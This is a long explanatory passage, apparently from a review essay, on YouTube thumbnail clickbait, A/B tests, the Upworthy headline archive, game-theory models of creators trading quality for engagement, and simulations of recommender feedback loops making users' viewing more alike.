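YouTube tells creators that changing a thumbnail may change a video's ranking, but only because viewers respond differently to the new one. A good thumbnail can therefore increase views both by drawing more clicks each time the video is shown and by leading YouTube to show it more often. Comparing view counts alone can't separate the thumbnail's effect from demand for the subject.

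Another problem with Islam and colleagues' data is that the labellers could see each video's view count and had instructions to consider whether views and likes suggested a pattern of deception. Using these labels to test whether clickbait gets more views would therefore be partly circular.

Naveed and colleagues cite earlier work that found a 14% higher click-through rate for misleading thumbnails than for accurate ones. They don't describe the videos studied or how the earlier researchers compared them, so the figure deserves little weight. Even if it is sound, it doesn't measure whether viewers kept watching after they clicked.

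### What YouTube's thumbnail test can settle

Randomisation solves most of these problems by showing the same video with different thumbnails to comparable groups of people. YouTube launched such a test for thumbnails in 2023 and extended it to titles in December 2025. According to YouTube (2025), creators had used the thumbnail version more than 15 million times by September 2025.

Under the current procedure, described in YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator uploads up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two. YouTube shows all the versions over the same period, for up to two weeks. It splits showings as evenly as it can, and each viewer sees the same version everywhere on the site, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Title A/B Testing Rolls Out Globally To Creators*. YouTube then compares each version's share of the total watch time.

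Suppose the baker tests three thumbnails, and each gets 10,000 showings.

| Thumbnail | Click-through rate | Average viewing per click | Minutes watched | Share of watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loaf | 4% | 5 minutes | 2,000 | 33% |
| Flattened loaf and horrified face | 5% | 4.8 minutes | 2,400 | 40% |
| Kitchen on fire | 8% | 2 minutes | 1,600 | 27% |

The thumbnail with the flattened loaf wins the test, even though the one with the burning kitchen gets more clicks. YouTube warns creators that many outside tools choose winners by click-through rate alone and often show the versions one after another. A news event or a change in the audience between versions could then decide the result.

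The test still measures watch time and does not check whether a thumbnail is accurate. If people who clicked on the burning kitchen stayed for slightly more than three minutes, perhaps because they expected to see the fire, the misleading thumbnail would win. YouTube would then show it to everybody, unless the creator overruled the result or the company removed it for breaking the rules.

A test can end with a winner, a finding that the versions performed the same, or no conclusion. YouTube's older page, *Test & compare thumbnails*, also had a "Preferred" category for versions that were probably better, but the current page omits it. YouTube cautions that some tests won't reach statistical significance, especially on channels with few views.

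A test comparing a thumbnail that has a 4% click-through rate with one that has 4.4%, a gain most creators would welcome, needs about 40,000 showings of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Differences in watch time are usually harder to detect, because some people leave after seconds and others stay to the end. An inconclusive result on a small channel is therefore poor evidence that thumbnails don't matter.

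With enough showings, a test can measure how a thumbnail affected one video among the people who saw it during those two weeks. YouTube notes that the result can change later, since early viewers are more likely to know the channel already. A regular viewer may click on the baker's new video whatever the thumbnail looks like, while a stranger has little else to judge it by.

To learn whether sensational thumbnails generally benefit creators, researchers would need to pool many tests and label each thumbnail as misleading, teasing, vivid or plain. YouTube has the data for this. The results would still cover only the versions that creators chose to test, so they wouldn't show how a false thumbnail would perform for a creator who never considered using one.

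Even the pooled results would miss some effects. The test splits showings evenly among the thumbnails, so it leaves out part of the gain a better thumbnail might later get from being recommended more often. Some of the extra minutes may also come from other videos on the same screen. If every baker switched to thumbnails with horrified faces, each might need one to keep up, without people watching any more baking overall. Two weeks is also too short to show whether disappointed viewers gradually stop trusting a channel.

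### The Upworthy headlines

The most closely related large body of public randomised evidence comes from news headlines. Upworthy, an American website that helped pioneer clickbait, ran a randomised trial for every article it published. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 of these trials in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. In each trial, Upworthy randomly assigned visitors to see different "packages" of headline and image for the same story and counted how many people clicked on each.

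*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) used this archive to study how negative words in headlines affect clicks. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, which summarizes such tests, reports that adding negative words raised click-through rates whatever the story was about. The tests compared headlines for the same story, so a popular subject or a large audience can't explain the result.

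Some tests in the Upworthy Research Archive had a randomisation problem. In a correction, Matias and colleagues reported that it had probably affected up to 7,004 experiments, or 22% of the archive, run between June 2013 and January 2014. The archive's *About the Archive* page advises against using tests from that period to establish causes. The archive's team checked earlier findings with the researchers behind six peer-reviewed studies and found that the problem hadn't materially changed any of them.

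The result is good evidence that wording can cause clicks, but much weaker evidence about YouTube thumbnails, because it concerns text headlines and not pictures. A negative headline can also be accurate, so the finding doesn't show that false promises attract more clicks. Upworthy also counted clicks, which YouTube began giving less weight in 2012. A headline that won at Upworthy might lose in a test like YouTube's if readers gave up after a paragraph.

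These differences also mean that we can't assume the Upworthy effect is the same size on YouTube. The direction probably carries over to some extent, because people choosing a video from a page of thumbnails also have very little information. No public study has measured how much watch time a misleading thumbnail gains or loses compared with an honest one for the same video.

### Rules and removals

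YouTube's rules forbid thumbnails that make viewers expect something that isn't in the video, and YouTube can remove the video or even the channel if a creator breaks them. It also advises creators to avoid misleading titles and images, shocking or disgusting images, and titles in capital letters, warning that these can put off new viewers. The advice doesn't mention withholding information, so a title can do this as long as it doesn't misrepresent the video.

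Naveed and colleagues found that 65 videos disappeared from their dataset over seven weeks, which is less than 5% even if every one of them was misleading. The misleading videos were 442 days old on average, and the ten most viewed averaged 924 days. They conclude that YouTube's enforcement is inefficient.

That seems likely, but the count is a rough measure. Creators sometimes delete their own videos, and without a removal rate for the honest videos, it is hard to tell how many of the 65 videos YouTube took down for their thumbnails. The ages come from videos that were still online when the researchers found them, so any that YouTube removed within hours are missing. YouTube may also have recommended some of the remaining videos less often, which a count of removals wouldn't show.

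In December 2024, YouTube announced stricter enforcement in India against misleading titles and thumbnails. India wasn't among the eight countries in the study, so the removal count can't show whether this worked. Testing it would require random samples of what Indian viewers saw before and after the change, preferably alongside similar samples from a country where the rules didn't change.

YouTube relies on user reports and automated detection. Naveed and colleagues argue that language models could check thumbnails before publication. They gave several models each video's thumbnail and subtitles, along with a written description of what happens in the video. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), classified 93.8% of videos correctly. Checking every upload with it would have cost about $25 million a month, or 0.5% of the researchers' estimate of YouTube's revenue.

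The accuracy figure looks less impressive outside a balanced dataset. The paper estimates that 20 million videos are uploaded a day. If 5% of them were misleading, a detector that caught 94% of the misleading videos and correctly cleared 93.1% of the honest ones, close to Claude's best results, would flag about 940,000 misleading videos and 1.3 million honest ones a day. Because more than half of the flagged videos would be honest, YouTube couldn't safely block videos based on the detector alone.

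Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes and cost less. The models in the study struggled with thumbnails that advertised a full film when the video contained only a slideshow or an unrelated voiceover, an obvious false promise that a person would spot within a minute.

### Bigger thumbnails and new tools

YouTube discourages misleading thumbnails, but its redesigned desktop homepage makes thumbnails larger and shows fewer videos at once. In Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Says Bigger Thumbnails Drove More Long-Form Views*, YouTube's Todd Beaupré reported that the change had increased engagement with long videos. He suggested that some viewers choose nothing when they have too many options.

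Beaupré based this on YouTube's own experiments but gave no figures. The result applies to the homepage as a whole, and any gain could come from larger images, fewer choices or both. It can't show whether sensational thumbnails gained more than plain ones, or whether showing fewer videos concentrated viewing on popular ones.

In July 2026, YouTube added thumbnail generation to Ask Studio, its AI assistant for creators. The assistant draws on the video's transcript and the channel's earlier videos, and creators can request a style such as "high-energy", according to PPC Land's *YouTube ends 2-year wait for Shorts thumbnails but blocks A/B testing*. Using the transcript could help keep thumbnails accurate. But the tool also makes it easy to produce several versions for a test, and more testing pushes creators towards whatever gains the most watch time. YouTube hasn't given figures on which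 effect is stronger.

The same month, YouTube began letting creators in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with them, upload their own thumbnails for Shorts. It opened the option to all creators in November, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube enables custom Shorts thumbnails*. Creators had wanted this for years, but it probably has little effect on what people watch. In January 2025, YouTube said that 99.9% of Shorts views start in the Shorts feed, where no thumbnail appears.

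Custom thumbnails matter more on a creator's channel page, where companies look before sponsoring the creator, and on television screens, where people browse rows of still images. When YouTube introduced custom thumbnails for Shorts, it offered no A/B tests for them, so creators had no built-in way to find out whether a more sensational thumbnail attracted more viewers.

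## A model of creators who choose between quality and clickbait

A thumbnail test compares versions of one video while every other creator changes nothing, so it can't show what happens when all creators respond to the ranking at once. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) used game theory to study this in *Clickbait vs. Quality*. They set out what creators, viewers and the platform want, then worked out what the creators would make. Their results cover the quality of what people watch and how much viewers benefit from it. The videos in the model have no subjects, so it can't be used to study individual diversity or homogenisation.

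### The rules of the game

Two or more creators each make one item, such as a video, and choose how much quality and how much "gaming" to put into it. Quality is effort that benefits viewers, such as careful editing. Gaming is anything that raises engagement but makes the item worse for viewers, such as a lurid thumbnail. Raising engagement through gaming also takes less effort than raising it through quality.

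Then a viewer arrives. The platform knows how much gaming this viewer tolerates, excludes any item the viewer would reject, and recommends the most engaging of the rest. The viewer's utility is how much better off they are watching the item than doing something else, and they leave if it would be negative. A creator gains 1 if their item is recommended, and pays the production cost either way.

The simplest version of the game is linear:

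- Viewer's utility = quality − gaming / t + α
- Engagement = quality + gaming
- Creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the viewer's tolerance for gaming, α is the utility of an item made with no effort, and γ is the cost of a unit of gaming when a unit of quality costs 1.

Suppose t is 2, α is 1 and γ is 0.1, and a creator wants an engagement of 5. Quality alone would cost 5. Gaming alone would cost only 0.5, but the viewer's utility would be 0 − 2.5 + 1 = −1.5, so the viewer would leave. The lowest-cost mix that keeps the viewer is a gaming level of 4 and a quality of 1. It costs 1.4 and gives the viewer a utility of 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, which is just enough for the viewer to stay.

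That comparison shows the relative costs, but no creator would spend 1.4 to win a recommendation worth 1. A creator would spend at most 1, which is enough for a gaming level of 3.33 and a quality of 0.67, giving an engagement of 4.

### Why quality and clickbait rise together

In this example, viewers tolerate a gaming level of up to 2 even if the item has no quality. Beyond that, each extra unit of gaming requires half a unit of quality to keep the viewer from leaving. A creator who wants to beat a rival's engagement therefore raises both. Quality and clickbait are complements here because higher quality lets a creator add more clickbait without losing viewers.

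Immorlica and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no creator can gain by changing only their own strategy. Creators choose their effort at random, because a rival could beat any fixed level every time by doing slightly more. With two creators, about a fifth of the time each makes an item with no quality and a gaming level between 0 and 2. The rest of the time, gaming falls between 2 and 3.33, and quality rises with it from 0 to 0.67. At every level of effort, the chance of winning is just high enough to offset the effort, so creators gain nothing on average.

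An item with more gaming therefore never has lower quality than an item with less. Immorlica and colleagues proved this for any model of this kind in which gaming takes effort and all viewers are equally tolerant of it. If tolerance varies, the rule still holds among items aimed at the same group of viewers, but it can fail across the whole platform.

### What ranking by engagement does to viewers

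The equilibrium depends on how the platform ranks items. With two creators and the same numbers as before, the formulas give these averages for what viewers watch:

| Platform recommends | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most engaging item | 0.39 | 2.76 | 3.15 | 0.01 |
| The highest-quality item | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| An acceptable item at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

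Ranking by quality is an ideal that no platform can fully achieve, because quality in this sense is hard to observe.

Immorlica and colleagues proved that when all viewers are equally tolerant, making gaming take more effort can lower the average quality of what people watch. In the example, average quality is 0.67 when gaming takes no effort, 0.39 when γ is 0.1, and zero when γ is 0.5 or more. Creators compete for a prize of fixed value, so the effort they put into gaming leaves less for quality. They suggest that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them.

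Viewers' utility casts doubt on that advice. When gaming is free in the example, its average level is 3.33 and viewers' utility is exactly zero. When γ is 0.5, viewers watch items of no quality, but gaming averages only 1.33 and their utility rises to 0.33. The model's measure of quality excludes the harm from gaming, so average quality can improve while viewers become worse off.

Ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can't happen when all viewers are equally tolerant, and the table shows that ranking by engagement produces much more engagement in that case. The proof assumes two creators, free gaming and many groups of viewers with well-separated tolerances, though the researchers' numerical estimates suggest that two groups are enough.

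Suppose gaming takes no effort, half the viewers tolerate almost none of it, and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. An item with enough gaming to attract the tolerant viewers drives away the strict ones, so each of the two creators must choose one group to aim for. Because they compete for only part of the audience, creators never put more than 0.5 into quality for strict viewers or 0.25 for tolerant ones. On a quarter of their visits, strict viewers find nothing acceptable to watch because both creators have aimed for the tolerant group. Average engagement is 0.41. If the platform ranked by quality instead, neither creator would use gaming, both would compete for all viewers, and average engagement would be 0.67.

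This example also shows that quality and clickbait don't always rise together. Items aimed at tolerant viewers have much more gaming than items aimed at strict ones, but their average quality is half as high (0.125 versus 0.25).

Ranking by engagement can leave viewers worse off than random recommendations, and always does when all viewers are equally tolerant and α is positive. Creators who compete on engagement add gaming until viewers are barely willing to stay. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to make any effort, so viewers get a benefit of α, which is 1 in the example. If α is zero or negative, viewers get no benefit under either system. If tolerance varies, either system can be better for viewers.

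This result depends heavily on α. A positive α means a video made with no effort is better than anything else the viewer could do, which is a generous assumption about a site where anyone can upload. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) treats a similar situation as a failure. In its model, if the platform matches viewers to their favourite topic and ignores quality, creators stop making an effort and quality collapses. The comparison with random recommendations is therefore better as a warning about engagement than as an argument for recommending at random.

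In real experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently keep coming back more than users with chronological feeds, according to the Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*. This seems to conflict with the model but doesn't refute it, because both groups see posts by the same creators, who have already adapted to engagement ranking.

### A test on tweets

Immorlica and colleagues have no video data, but they checked the link between quality and gaming on Twitter posts. They used a survey from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The survey asked Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and in a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Immorlica and colleagues used the number of likes on a tweet as a proxy for its quality, and the reader's rating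 of how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, as a proxy for gaming.

Immorlica and colleagues say the data came from 1,730 participants, but Milli and colleagues report 806 people, who could take part once in each of four waves. The 1,730 is probably the number of completed surveys.

The analysis used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

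| | All tweets | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All of these except the 0.004 are statistically significant, but they are small. In the engagement-ranked feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets alone, so part of it probably comes from a difference between the two kinds. For instance, political tweets may be both angrier and more popular.

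A bigger problem is that likes are a form of engagement, which gaming raises by definition in the model. If anger makes people press the like button, angry tweets will get more likes even when they are no better than calm ones. A stronger test would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how people reacted, such as ratings by independent judges.

The survey is better evidence for the model's premise that people can engage with content they don't value. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets that were almost half a standard deviation angrier than those in the chronological feed, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. But the survey compared two selections of existing tweets, so it can't show whether the algorithm changed what people wrote.

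The Integrity Institute also reports that the most engaging content on many platforms is often low quality, with a lot of clickbait and spam. If that is right, it counts against the version of the model where all viewers are equally tolerant, because in that version the most engaging item is also the best one. It is consistent with the version that has both strict and tolerant viewers.

### Can viewers judge a video before they watch it?

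In the model, viewers know an item's quality and level of gaming before they decide whether to watch. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is a serious one for clickbait, because a false thumbnail works only if viewers can't tell it is false.

If neither viewers nor the platform could judge items in the original example, a creator could put the whole value of the prize into gaming, reaching a level of 10 with no quality. Quality would no longer let a creator use more clickbait, so the two would stop rising together.

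The assumption is more reasonable if the platform can predict which videos a viewer would regret and filter them out, as YouTube tries to do with its surveys. Immorlica and colleagues also suggest that, where clicks are the target, a negative utility could mean that a disappointed viewer quits the platform. But a creator who uses a false thumbnail keeps all the clicks it gains and bears only a small part of the loss when a viewer quits YouTube.

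Audiences seem to learn to avoid clickbait to some extent. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021), a Swedish university centre, summarised a study of news outlets on social media. On Facebook, outlets gained clicks, likes and shares by posting more clickbait until it made up about 21% of their posts. Beyond that, more clickbait put readers off. On Twitter, the best proportion was 6%. This fits the idea that people tolerate a limited amount of clickbait and that tolerance varies between audiences. The finding may not apply as well to video, because readers come across the same news outlets repeatedly, while a viewer may never have seen a video's creator before.

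In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) assume that judging quality takes effort. Creators in their model make either good or bad items and earn the same for each view. Viewers either make the effort to search for good items or watch whatever comes up.

Suppose there are 20 videos, a viewer has time for 10, and a good video is worth 1 more to the viewer than a bad one. Searching helps most when exactly half the videos are good. In that case, someone who searches watches 10 good videos, while someone who doesn't watches 5 on average, so the benefit of searching is at most 5. If the effort of searching outweighs that benefit, nobody searches. Creators then have no reason to make good videos, so quality collapses.

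How much creators earn per view doesn't affect this threshold. Paying them more can't sustain quality if viewers find it too much trouble to look for good videos, because bad videos earn the higher rate too. According to Chujyo and colleagues, better search, labels or recommendations could help by making good videos easier to find.

### Videos people value and videos they keep watching

Clickbait can arise in Immorlica and colleagues' game because engagement differs from the viewer's utility. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the two are the same, so creators can't gain from tricks that annoy viewers. Creators in this game compete by specialising in different types of content. They specialise more when recommendations closely follow each person's preferences, and make more similar content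 when recommendations are more random. This result is about how similar creators' output is, which is different from how similar people's viewing is.

Engagement and utility can diverge even when a platform wants only to please its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain that this happens because people often do things they don't want to do. In their example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might take this as a request for more, when the guest is hoping somebody will move the bowl.

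Their model splits a viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p, called "moreishness". Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Its interest survives each video with probability q, called "span". Once that interest is gone, further videos are worth nothing to the viewer, but the session continues until the impulsive self doesn't go straight on to another video.

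If v is the average value of a video while the viewer is interested, and W is the value of spending the same time on something else, then on average

videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value of the session = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the viewer wants, and the second covers the part when they can't stop. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

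| | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish videos | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Videos with lasting interest | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five videos to nine, but one makes the viewer much better off and the other much worse off. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish between them.

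If moreishness rises to 0.83, the viewer watches ten videos and gets no net value from the session. If it rises further, the viewer, who can foresee how a typical visit will go, stops visiting. As moreishness increases, then, engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". So if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the viewer with a net value of zero.

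If more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, viewers may be best off with some moreishness, but maximizing engagement still leaves them with no benefit.

Immorlica and colleagues use this model as an example, treating span as quality and moreishness as gaming. The example makes their assumption about viewers' knowledge easier to accept, since people only need to know how their visits usually turn out. But it fits compulsive viewing better than false thumbnails, because someone who clicks on a false thumbnail of a burning kitchen may stop watching within seconds.

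Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) argue in *Recommendation and Temptation* that recommending whatever is most worthwhile often fails because people won't choose it. One of the three ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

In the model, each item has an "enrichment" value and a "temptation" value, and people choose by a weighted average of the two. For example, a viewer might put 40% of the weight on enrichment and 60% on temptation, and always have prank videos available on another app.

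| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Cookery show | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Prank videos elsewhere | 2 | 7 | 5.0 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the viewer leaves for the prank videos and gets an enrichment of 2. If it recommends the cookery show, the viewer stays and gets 5. A platform that wants to benefit its viewers therefore has to consider temptation as well as enrichment.

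Anwar and colleagues estimate the two values by combining what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They assume that people give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing. In simulations and on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, their method beat recommenders that ignored temptation. These results are encouraging, but neither evaluation tested whether real viewers end up happier.

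Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, are more optimistic about what platforms would have to give up. In their model, a platform can show popular items alongside riskier ones that a particular viewer might love. It then learns what people value while losing little engagement, and if it is patient enough, it can get close to the best possible result on both.

### Removing videos whose clicks outrun their value

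*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem closer to ordinary clickbait, in which an item's value becomes clear only after somebody clicks. It builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and sees how well that option did. Over many rounds, the learner comes to favour the best option.

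In the "strategic click-bandit" model, each option is an item whose creator wants as many clicks as possible. The item's value after a click is fixed, but the creator chooses its click-through rate at the start by making the title and thumbnail more or less enticing. The platform doesn't know the value or the click-through rate in advance.

The platform wants clicks on valuable items, but it also wants the click-through rate to match the value. One way to write this is

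platform's utility = click-through rate × value − λ × (click-through rate − value)²,

where λ is how much the platform minds a mismatch. When λ is 5, the platform's ideal click-through rate is 1.1 times the item's value. It wants thumbnails to be slightly flattering, since attractive ones bring in useful clicks.

Suppose the best item has a value of 0.8 and the next best has 0.7. The ideal click-through rate for the best item is 0.88, which gives the platform a utility of 0.672 each time it shows the item. If the creator exaggerates until everyone clicks, utility falls to 0.6. The formula gives a loss of 0.072 per showing, although the paper reports 0.1 or more.

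Even with perfect information about the items, a learner that always shows the most valuable one can't prevent exaggerated thumbnails. It shows the same item whatever the thumbnail looks like, so the creator has an incentive to exaggerate. Picking the item with the highest utility doesn't help either, because the exaggerated item still gives the platform 0.6, while the next best would give only 0.51 even with an ideal thumbnail. Over 50,000 showings, the platform loses 3,600 units of utility.

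Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule called UCB-S that makes exaggeration risky. It works in four steps:

1. Show the remaining item with the highest plausible value, given the data so far.
2. Record whether people click and how valuable the item proves to be when they do.
3. Calculate a margin of error for the click-through rate and the value.
4. Remove the item permanently if its click-through rate is too high or too low for its value, even after allowing for those margins.

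If the rule removes every item, the platform goes back to choosing among all of them at random.

In the example, the learner would have to show the exaggerated item about 6,600 times to determine with confidence that its click-through rate was too high, assuming the measured averages matched the true ones. The creator would get about 6,600 clicks before the learner stopped showing it. With a click-through rate of 0.88, the same item could stay for all 50,000 rounds and get as many as 44,000 clicks. Creators are therefore better off with a more honest thumbnail, even though the platform never pays or fines anyone.

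The threat is strongest for creators of the best items, who have the most showings to lose. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in every Nash equilibrium, the best items have click-through rates close to the ideal, and the gap shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Creators of worse items can exaggerate more, because the platform shows those items too rarely to measure them precisely. The platform's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only about double the loss, and in general no rule can do much better.

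The researchers also simulated four items with values from 0.675 to 0.75. The creators all started with a click-through rate of 1 and adjusted it after each of 20 batches of 50,000 rounds. Under UCB-S, the best item moved close to its ideal rate, while the others stayed further above theirs. Under a standard learner with no screening, all four rates stayed close to 1. UCB-S did worse than the standard learner at first, because it removed the exaggerated items and then had to choose at random.

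Screening helps only if the platform regards a misleading click as harmful. If λ is zero, the platform's utility is just the click-through rate times the value, much like YouTube's old score of expected watch time per showing. The platform and the creators then both want as many clicks as possible. In practice, a false thumbnail lowers the average value of a click, because disappointed viewers leave early. The model leaves this out by fixing the value in advance, so it probably understates how much a watch-time ranking discourages clickbait by itself.

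UCB-S would also be hard to use on a video platform. A high click-through rate may just reflect a loyal audience. Creators can mislead the recommender in other ways, and *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) studies one of them, misreporting an item's features. Many videos are never shown the thousands of times that the rule requires. A creator whose video was removed could also upload it again under a new title, and the platform would have to start measuring from scratch.

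## Simulations in which the loop makes users more alike

Computer simulations can show how people's viewing might become more alike, which the game-theory models of clickbait cannot. Researchers invent users with known tastes, let a recommender learn from what those users choose, and compare their choices with those the same users would have made under a different recommender. In many simulations, recommenders that keep retraining on choices they have influenced make users more alike. But the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the researchers measure similarity and how they program the simulated users to choose.

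### A hundred users and a perfect recommender

Much of this work builds on a simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). The simulation uses textbook recommendation methods, which are far simpler than the neural network YouTube was using in 2016.

The simulation has 100 users, and ten new items appear in each round. (The paper mentions 1,000 rounds, but its training schedules add up to 100.) Each user has fixed tastes across 20 attributes. The better an item's attributes match those tastes, the higher its true utility to that user, a number between 0 and 1. Users can perceive about 98% of an item's utility before choosing it, while the recommender has no access to it and has to learn from their choices.

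In each round, every user picks one item they haven't had before. To choose, they multiply each item's perceived utility by a factor that falls with its place in the recommended list. The factor is 1 for first place, 0.57 for second and 0.16 for tenth, so a user prefers an item with a perceived utility of 0.5 in first place to one with 0.8 in second. Users perceive utility almost perfectly, but the order of the list heavily influences their choices. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other versions of this factor.

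They compared four kinds of recommender:

- Popularity recommends the items that most users have chosen, in the same order for everyone.
- Content filtering recommends items whose attributes match what the user chose before.
- Social filtering recommends items that the user's connections have chosen.
- Matrix factorisation looks for hidden patterns in who chose what, and uses them to predict what each user will choose.

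The simulation also included two benchmarks, a recommender that orders items at random and an "ideal" one with access to every user's true utilities. In one version, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations, and then ran for another 50. In the other, each started training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

Chaney and colleagues measured homogenisation with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two users have both chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and share four, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should share some items even if the recommendations are perfect, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same two people had under the ideal recommender and counted only the excess as homogenisation.

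Training the recommenders once made similar users slightly more alike than the ideal, but only temporarily. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed overlap above the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Overlap between randomly paired users also exceeded the ideal. The popularity recommender had the largest effect on these pairs and content filtering the smallest.

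Users who lost the most utility compared with the ideal generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that homogenisation pushes some people into worse choices. That may be right, but a recommender that wrongly predicts the tastes of an unusual user would produce both the overlap and the loss, even if neither caused the other.

Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users more alike by similar amounts, but total consumption was more unequal across items with matrix factorisation.

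### How a lucky lead turns into evidence

Chaney and colleagues attribute the excess to algorithmic confounding. Suppose a platform has two equally good videos about sourdough, A and B. Each day, ninety viewers watch one video each, and two-thirds choose whichever is on top.

1. On the first day, the platform knows nothing, so it puts each video on top for half of the viewers. Each should get 45 views, but by luck A gets 48 and B gets 42.
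2. The recommender trains on these counts and puts A on top for everyone. The next day, A gets 60 views and B gets 30.
3. The recommender retrains on totals of 108 and 72. Its own placement produced most of that gap, but it treats the gap as stronger evidence for A.
4. After ten days, A has 588 views and B has 312.

A lead of 48 to 42 could easily be luck. One of 588 to 312 is far too large to be luck, but it still doesn't mean A is better.

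The viewers have also become more alike. On the first day, two viewers picked at random had a 50% chance of watching the same video. After that, the chance was (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 56%. Because the videos are equally good, this change didn't benefit any viewer.

The lead grows because the recommender always puts the leader on top. If it had put A on top for only 53% of viewers, matching A's share of first-day views, A would have received about 51% of the next day's views and its lead would have shrunk.

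A platform can correct the error if it records where it placed each video. Given those placements, two equally good videos would have received 585 and 315 views over the ten days, almost exactly what A and B got. Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting methods that correct for a recommender's influence. With repeated training, these could both raise utility and reduce homogenisation, though the researchers call the result preliminary.

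Confounding also distorts comparisons between algorithms. If researchers judged algorithms by how well each predicted these ten days of views, an algorithm that ranks by popularity would score well, because a popularity ranking helped produce those views. Chaney and colleagues warn that this could affect research that uses MovieLens, a set of film ratings from a site that makes its own recommendations.

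### One line of code

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran it 400 times instead of ten, and got broadly similar results. But the description left some details unclear, such as whether a new item could reappear in a user's list after its first round. The team tried many versions and chose the one that came closest to the original results, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

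The conclusion also depended on how users were paired. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the recommender represented as most similar. In *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), Winecoff, Sun and colleagues changed one line of code out of hundreds to pair each user with the person whose true tastes were most similar. With this pairing, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

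Suppose Ann and Ben both love baking videos, but the recommender wrongly classifies Ann as a football fan like Carl and shows football to both Ann and Carl. Ann's viewing now overlaps too much with Carl's and too little with Ben's. The original measure shows homogenisation because it compares Ann with Carl, but under the new measure, which compares her with Ben, viewing has become less alike.

Both measures mostly reflect whether the recommender groups people correctly. Comparing random pairs of users gives better evidence of whether a whole audience is converging, and changing the way similar users are matched doesn't affect that comparison. The original finding that repeated training makes the population more alike therefore still holds despite this criticism, at least within the model.

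Lucherini and colleagues also let creators adapt by making more of what users had chosen. Each creator's output narrowed under every recommender, even the random one, and narrowed most under popularity and social filtering. Creators didn't necessarily become more like each other, since each could specialise in something different.

The effect on users in that version is less clear. Lucherini and colleagues report that the average distance between users' typical items rose by more than the ideal, and interpret this as homogenisation. But a larger distance should mean that users became less alike. They are right that the Jaccard index can miss changes in how similar users' typical items are. If two people each watch only their favourite creator, and the two creators start making similar videos, the viewers still share no videos even though their viewing has become more alike.

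### Narrower people or a narrower audience

Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulations of "filter bubbles" and found that some measured how one person's choices changed over time, while others measured differences between people or groups. In one simulation, by Aridor and others, recommendations kept each person's consumption from narrowing but still made users more alike.

In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar and colleagues measured both effects in the same simulation. In each of 100 rounds, 1,000 users each chose one item from a catalogue that began with ten items and grew by five a round. Every item had a quality and a position on a genre scale. Its utility to a user was its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's taste. Users saw both quality and genre imperfectly, so they also used whatever information the recommender provided.

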